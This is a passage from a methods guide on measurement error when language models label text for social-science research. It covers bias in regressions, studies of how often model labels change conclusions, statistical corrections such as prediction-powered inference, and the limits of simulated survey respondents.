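| Model and journalists | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Model and news readers | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Experts and journalists | 0.42 | 0.42 |

With 100 countries, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the model and the journalists would be about 0.01 to 0.39 in the first case and 0.41 to 0.68 in the second, which is just enough to tell the two cases apart. With 60 countries, the intervals would overlap. The researcher can judge the model against the correlation between the experts and the journalists, since even good experts wouldn't match the journalists closely.

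The journalists' answers would also contain errors. Reporters in the least free countries may be afraid to describe pressure from officials, and those who are willing to talk may not be typical. The researcher could supplement the interviews with records that don't depend on people's willingness to talk, such as court files on prosecutions of reporters, where accessible. But a country that jails few reporters because none dare to criticize the government would look freer in them than it is, so the records would need the same scrutiny as the interviews.

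The researcher could spend much less by interviewing journalists only in the 20 countries where the model's rating differs most from the news readers' ratings. If the journalists sided with the model in most of these countries, its ratings would have to reflect something beyond the countries' general reputation. Because the countries were chosen for their large disagreements, the result would not give a correlation for countries in general.

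## What the remaining error does to research results

The political scientist with ten thousand speeches wants to know whether politicians sound more populist when unemployment rises. Scores that agree well with human ratings still contain errors that enter the regression. Even small errors can produce a false finding if they are related to the other variables, but fairly large ones can be almost harmless if they are not.

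### Random error in a predictor

Say the true populism of speeches, X, has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model's score S is X plus a random error e with a standard deviation of 10. The scores then correlate 0.89 with true populism, which would pass almost any agreement check. Each extra point of populism gets a speech 0.5 more shares online. If the researcher regresses shares, Y, on the model's score, the expected coefficient is

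Cov(S, Y) / Var(S) = 0.5 × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(e)) = 0.5 × 400/500 = 0.4

The error adds to the variance of the score but not to its covariance with shares, so the coefficient is 20% too small. If the score is the outcome instead, as in the unemployment study, random error makes the coefficient less precise but doesn't shrink it.

When a regression includes a related variable, noise in the populism score can create a false effect for that variable, so researchers who conclude that noise can only make their results too cautious are mistaken. For example, the researcher might also control for anger, measured perfectly, which correlates 0.8 with populism, has the same standard deviation, and has no effect on shares. Anger predicts 64% of the variance in populism, which leaves 144 of the 400, while the error variance is still 100. The coefficient for populism falls to 0.5 × 144/244, or about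 0.30. Anger gets a coefficient of about 0.16 because it is correlated with the populism that the noisy score misses. With enough speeches, that false effect would be highly significant.

### Errors that differ between groups

The hypothetical model that overrated anger in women's speeches would have produced a false gender difference, and yes-or-no labels can also produce false differences between groups. Suppose a researcher uses a model to compare incivility on two forums, with 5,000 posts from each. The model detects uncivil posts equally well on both, but it more often mistakes the second forum's slang for rudeness.

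| | First forum | Second forum |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that are uncivil | 20% | 20% |
| Uncivil posts the model catches | 90% | 90% |
| Civil posts the model wrongly flags | 3% | 10% |
| Posts the model labels uncivil | 20.4% | 26.0% |

The model labels 93% of the posts correctly, with a kappa of 0.79. The two forums are equally uncivil, but the model's labels make the second look 5.6 points more uncivil (95% confidence interval about 4 to 7 points).

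Ludwig and colleagues restate an old econometric result that applies here. When the model's label is the outcome in a regression, the error in each coefficient equals the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same variables. The model overstates incivility by 0.4 points on the first forum and 6.0 on the second, and the 5.6-point difference between those errors accounts for the entire finding.

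Regression coefficients stay unbiased if the labeling errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains, but an accuracy figure can't show whether the errors meet this condition. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the labels were 90% accurate, but the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. The direction of the error can also depend on the model. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that some models label too leniently, which would make online discussion look safer than it is, while others favor neutral labels, which would make public opinion look less polarized than it is.

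### How often conclusions change

Ludwig and colleagues tested how much this matters in two applications. In the first, five GPT models labeled financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company, each with nine prompts. The prompts differed in small ways, such as whether they included an instruction to act as a finance expert or to think step by step. The researchers then regressed the company's stock returns over the next one, five and ten days on the labels. The estimated relationship varied in size and even direction across the combinations of model and prompt. The regression also controlled for each model's rating of how important the news was, so some of this variation may come from changes in that control variable rather than in the labels.

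The second application doesn't have that complication. GPT models labeled the policy topics of 10,000 bills in Congress, and the researchers regressed each topic on facts about the bill's sponsor, such as party. Estimates again varied in size, statistical significance and sign. In *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) extended the test to Claude and Gemini, using congressional speeches about immigration from 1880 to 2020. The estimated gap in tone between the parties varied in size and significance with the model and prompt.

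*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often such variation leads to a wrong conclusion. The researchers used 18 models, with several prompts per task, to repeat 37 labeling tasks from published studies, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels.

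GPT-4o did best. When the human labels showed no significant difference, its labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, its labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The study's main figure, wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases, is the average of the 26% and the combined 36%. Random labels led to wrong conclusions in 53% of cases. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off by 40% on average.

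This is a harsh way to count, because a p-value of 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with the model's counts as a wrong conclusion even though the two estimates may be nearly identical. A second team of human coders would probably have reversed some of these borderline results too. But errors were also common for results far from the significance threshold, and the researchers had made the tasks easier by removing texts on which human coders disagreed. Current models would probably do better, though improvements were already small among the largest models in the study.

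The usual checks gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. Higher F1 generally went with fewer of them, but on one task half the conclusions were wrong even with an F1 of 0.93. Agreement among the human coders didn't predict the risk of a wrong conclusion, and a model that passed the alternative annotator test could still give unreliable results. These checks measure how many errors a model makes, but the conclusion depends on which texts the model gets wrong.

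The study also shows how easily someone could cheat by choosing the model and prompt that give the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. A reader who sees just the chosen combination can't detect the cheating, so the researchers recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried.

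### Correcting an average

The validation sample, which many researchers use only to calculate agreement, can also correct the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple formula for an average:

corrected average = model's average on all the texts − (model's average on the validation sample − human average on the validation sample)

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 texts as positive. The researcher draws another 500 texts at random from the same source and has both the model and people label them. The model labels 31% of these as positive and people label 26%, so the model overstates the share by 5 points. Subtracting those 5 points from the original 30% gives a corrected estimate of 25%.

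The formula gives an answer below 26%, the figure that people found, because the model labeled a slightly larger share of the 500 texts positive than of the 10,000. This suggests that the random sample happened to contain slightly too many positive texts.

The variance of the corrected estimate has two parts:

Var(model − human) / 500 + Var(model) / 10,000

The first part of the variance comes from estimating the model's error on only 500 texts, and it depends on how often the model and the people disagree. If the model alone labeled 40 of the texts "positive" and the people alone labeled 15 "positive", the difference between their labels has a variance of 0.1075, and dividing by 500 gives 0.000215. The second part comes from having a finite sample of 10,000 texts, and is 0.21/10,000, or 0.000021. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 1.5 percentage points.

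| Estimate | Share positive | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 30% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| Human labels only | 26% | 22.2% to 29.8% |
| Corrected | 25% | 22.0% to 28.0% |

The interval from the model's labels is by far the narrowest, but it ignores the model's errors and doesn't contain the corrected estimate. About 91% of the corrected estimate's variance comes from the 500 validation texts. Having the model label a million texts would only reduce its margin of error from 3.0 points to 2.9, so a more precise estimate requires more human labels or a more accurate model.

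If the model were very inaccurate, this formula could give a wider interval than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the adjustment to the human figure by a weight calculated from the data. In the example, the best weight is about 0.67, so the estimate becomes 26 − 0.67 × (31 − 30), or 25.3%, and the margin falls to 2.7 points. For a useless model, the weight would be close to zero, leaving the human average almost unchanged.

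With the best weight and a very large number of model-labeled texts, n human labels are worth about

n / (1 − r²)

human labels, where r is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. At a correlation of 0.6, 500 human labels are worth about 780. Doubling their value takes a correlation of 0.71, and multiplying it by ten takes 0.95. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for working out how many human labels a study needs, and warns that researchers who count the model's labels as human ones will plan studies that are too small.

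The researcher also has to keep the validation sample out of the model's development. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that if the researcher uses the same 500 labels to train the model and then to correct for its errors, those errors will look smaller than they are and the confidence interval will be too narrow. Testing many prompts on those texts and keeping the best one would have a similar effect.

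### Correcting a regression

Egami and colleagues developed a method for regressions in which the text label is the outcome, called design-based supervised learning. The researcher gives every text a corrected label, or pseudo-outcome:

pseudo-outcome = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and any other useful information. Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person labeled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text is chosen for human labeling. For a text that nobody labeled, the pseudo-outcome is the prediction. The method splits the data so that it never uses a text's own human label to make the prediction for that text.

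Suppose people label a random 250 of the 5,000 posts on each of the two forums, so π is 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, let g be the model's label itself. If the model labeled one of these posts uncivil (1) and the person labeled it civil (0), its pseudo-outcome is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1), or −19. That score would be absurd for a single post, but it corrects the forum's average because the post represents 20 posts and the model probably made similar mistakes on others. The researcher then runs the ordinary regression on the pseudo-outcomes. On average, the false difference of 5.6 points disappears, and the estimate has a margin of about 5 points, compared with 7 for the human labels alone.

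The method works even if the model is badly biased, but the researcher has to know π, the chance of being selected for labeling, for every text, and it can't be zero for any of them. Some texts can have a higher chance than others, as when a researcher oversamples possible threats, because dividing by π corrects for it. Picking texts because they look interesting doesn't work, since nobody knows what chance the other texts had. Labeling only the English posts in a multilingual collection doesn't work either, because the sample contains no information about errors in the other languages.

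*Measurement with Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) treats all these corrections as ways to handle missing data, since most texts have no human label. Choosing the texts to label at random makes them comparable to the rest. For a simple average, when every text is equally likely to be chosen, the paper's general formula reduces to the prediction-powered one. Software is available for both methods, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* includes tutorials for the packages ppi_py and dsl.

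When the score is a predictor, the researcher can correct its coefficient by regressing the human ratings on the model's scores in the validation sample and dividing the coefficient by the slope. In the example of populism and shares, the slope would be about 0.8, and dividing the shrunken coefficient of 0.4 by 0.8 recovers 0.5. This shortcut assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever else affects shares. It will fail if the model gives famous speakers higher scores and famous speakers also get more shares. Dell and Rambachan give a more general correction that doesn't need this assumption.

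### How well the corrections work

In one of Egami and colleagues' tests, a model labeled 500 texts for misinformation with 78% accuracy. Its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 points, and the 95% interval almost never contained the true share. After the estimate was corrected using 100 human labels, the interval contained the true share 96% of the time. The typical error of the corrected estimate was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For detecting empathy, where the model was only 40% accurate, the correction still gave valid intervals, but the estimates were no more precise than those from the human labels alone.

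Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly drew 5,000 of the congressional bills and used the human labels for only 250 of them. The uncorrected coefficients were substantially biased for most combinations of topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt. The corrected coefficients were reliably unbiased, and always more accurate on average than coefficients estimated from the 250 human labels alone. The correction also makes it harder for researchers to get a convenient result by trying different models and prompts, because the corrected coefficients all estimate the same quantity, although they still vary by chance.

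*Large Language Model Hacking* reports less encouraging results. Corrected estimates produced far fewer false positives than mixing human and model labels, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used a model. These results probably differ from Ludwig and colleagues' because of the tasks and the way of counting. The bills have fairly clear topics, while some of the 37 tasks in *Large Language Model Hacking* were so hard that models' average F1 was about 0.2. Also, a modest gain in precision often won't change whether a result is significant. With a weak model and a sizable human sample, it may be best to leave out the model's labels.

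### Errors in the human labels

All of these methods correct the model's labels toward the human ones, but they don't show whether the human labels capture the construct. If the people who labeled the 500 texts had missed sarcasm and the true share was 30%, the uncorrected estimate would have been right, and the correction would have made it 5 points too low.

Even random mistakes by human coders can bias the estimated share of positive texts. If 20% of texts are truly positive and a coder mislabels a random 10% of all texts, the coder will call 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, of them positive. The errors don't cancel because there are four times as many negative texts to mislabel. A larger validation sample would only give a more precise estimate of the 26%. It would be better to have several people label each text and settle their disagreements, even if this means labeling fewer texts.

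For some constructs, researchers have no human measure that they trust enough to use as the standard. They can instead try to infer the true labels from the pattern of agreement among several models. The simplest version of this method requires that the models' errors be independent once the true label is known. Dell and Rambachan tested this assumption with the bills and the immigration speeches, taking human labels as the truth, and found strongly correlated errors across models and across prompts. They suggest reporting a range of estimates based on how strongly the errors might be correlated. A range reflects the uncertainty better than assuming independence does, but it may be too wide to be useful.

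### Simulated respondents

Some researchers go further and have a model answer surveys or take part in experiments in place of people. The prompt might describe a 60-year-old teacher, present one version of an experiment, and ask how the teacher would respond. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines a common justification for this, in which researchers show that a model reproduces some known human results and then use it to study questions for which they have no human data.

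Hullman and colleagues argue that a partial match can't support the second step. The model may have seen the known experiments in training, so its success on them may not carry over to new ones. Of 53 reviewed studies that compared models with human participants, only one tested the model on new scenarios. Even a model that predicts individual answers well can misestimate an effect if its errors differ between the groups being compared, as they did on the two forums.

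The largest replication cited covered 156 published studies. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant effects for up to 83% of the results that had not been significant with people. If a single model had both rates, a significant result from it would be no evidence that the effect was real.

Realistic answers are a poor guide to an intervention's effect for a similar reason. If a reminder raises vaccination from 60% to 63%, a simulation that predicts 61% with or without the reminder is within 2 points in both cases but shows no effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested three models against an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled human ones was only weakly related to how accurately they reproduced the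 experiment's effects, and choosing models or prompts for realism sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) found that fine-tuning on data from related trials, or from a pilot of the same trial, could teach models to reproduce people's outcomes without teaching them how the intervention changed those outcomes.

Researchers can correct simulated answers with a sample of real participants, using the same methods as for text labels, but so far they have gained little from it. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. For a simple average, a gain that small would mean a correlation of only about 0.35 between the simulated and human decisions. People's choices are hard to predict, and the same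 person may answer the same question differently on another day, so the gains may stay small even with better models. The potential gains are usually larger for text labels, because trained readers of the same text tend to agree more closely.

Simulation carries less risk when researchers use it only to decide which of many possible experiments to run with people. Hullman and colleagues accept this use but warn that the effects social scientists look for are often small, so even a slight bias in the model could lead researchers to pursue many effects that don't exist.
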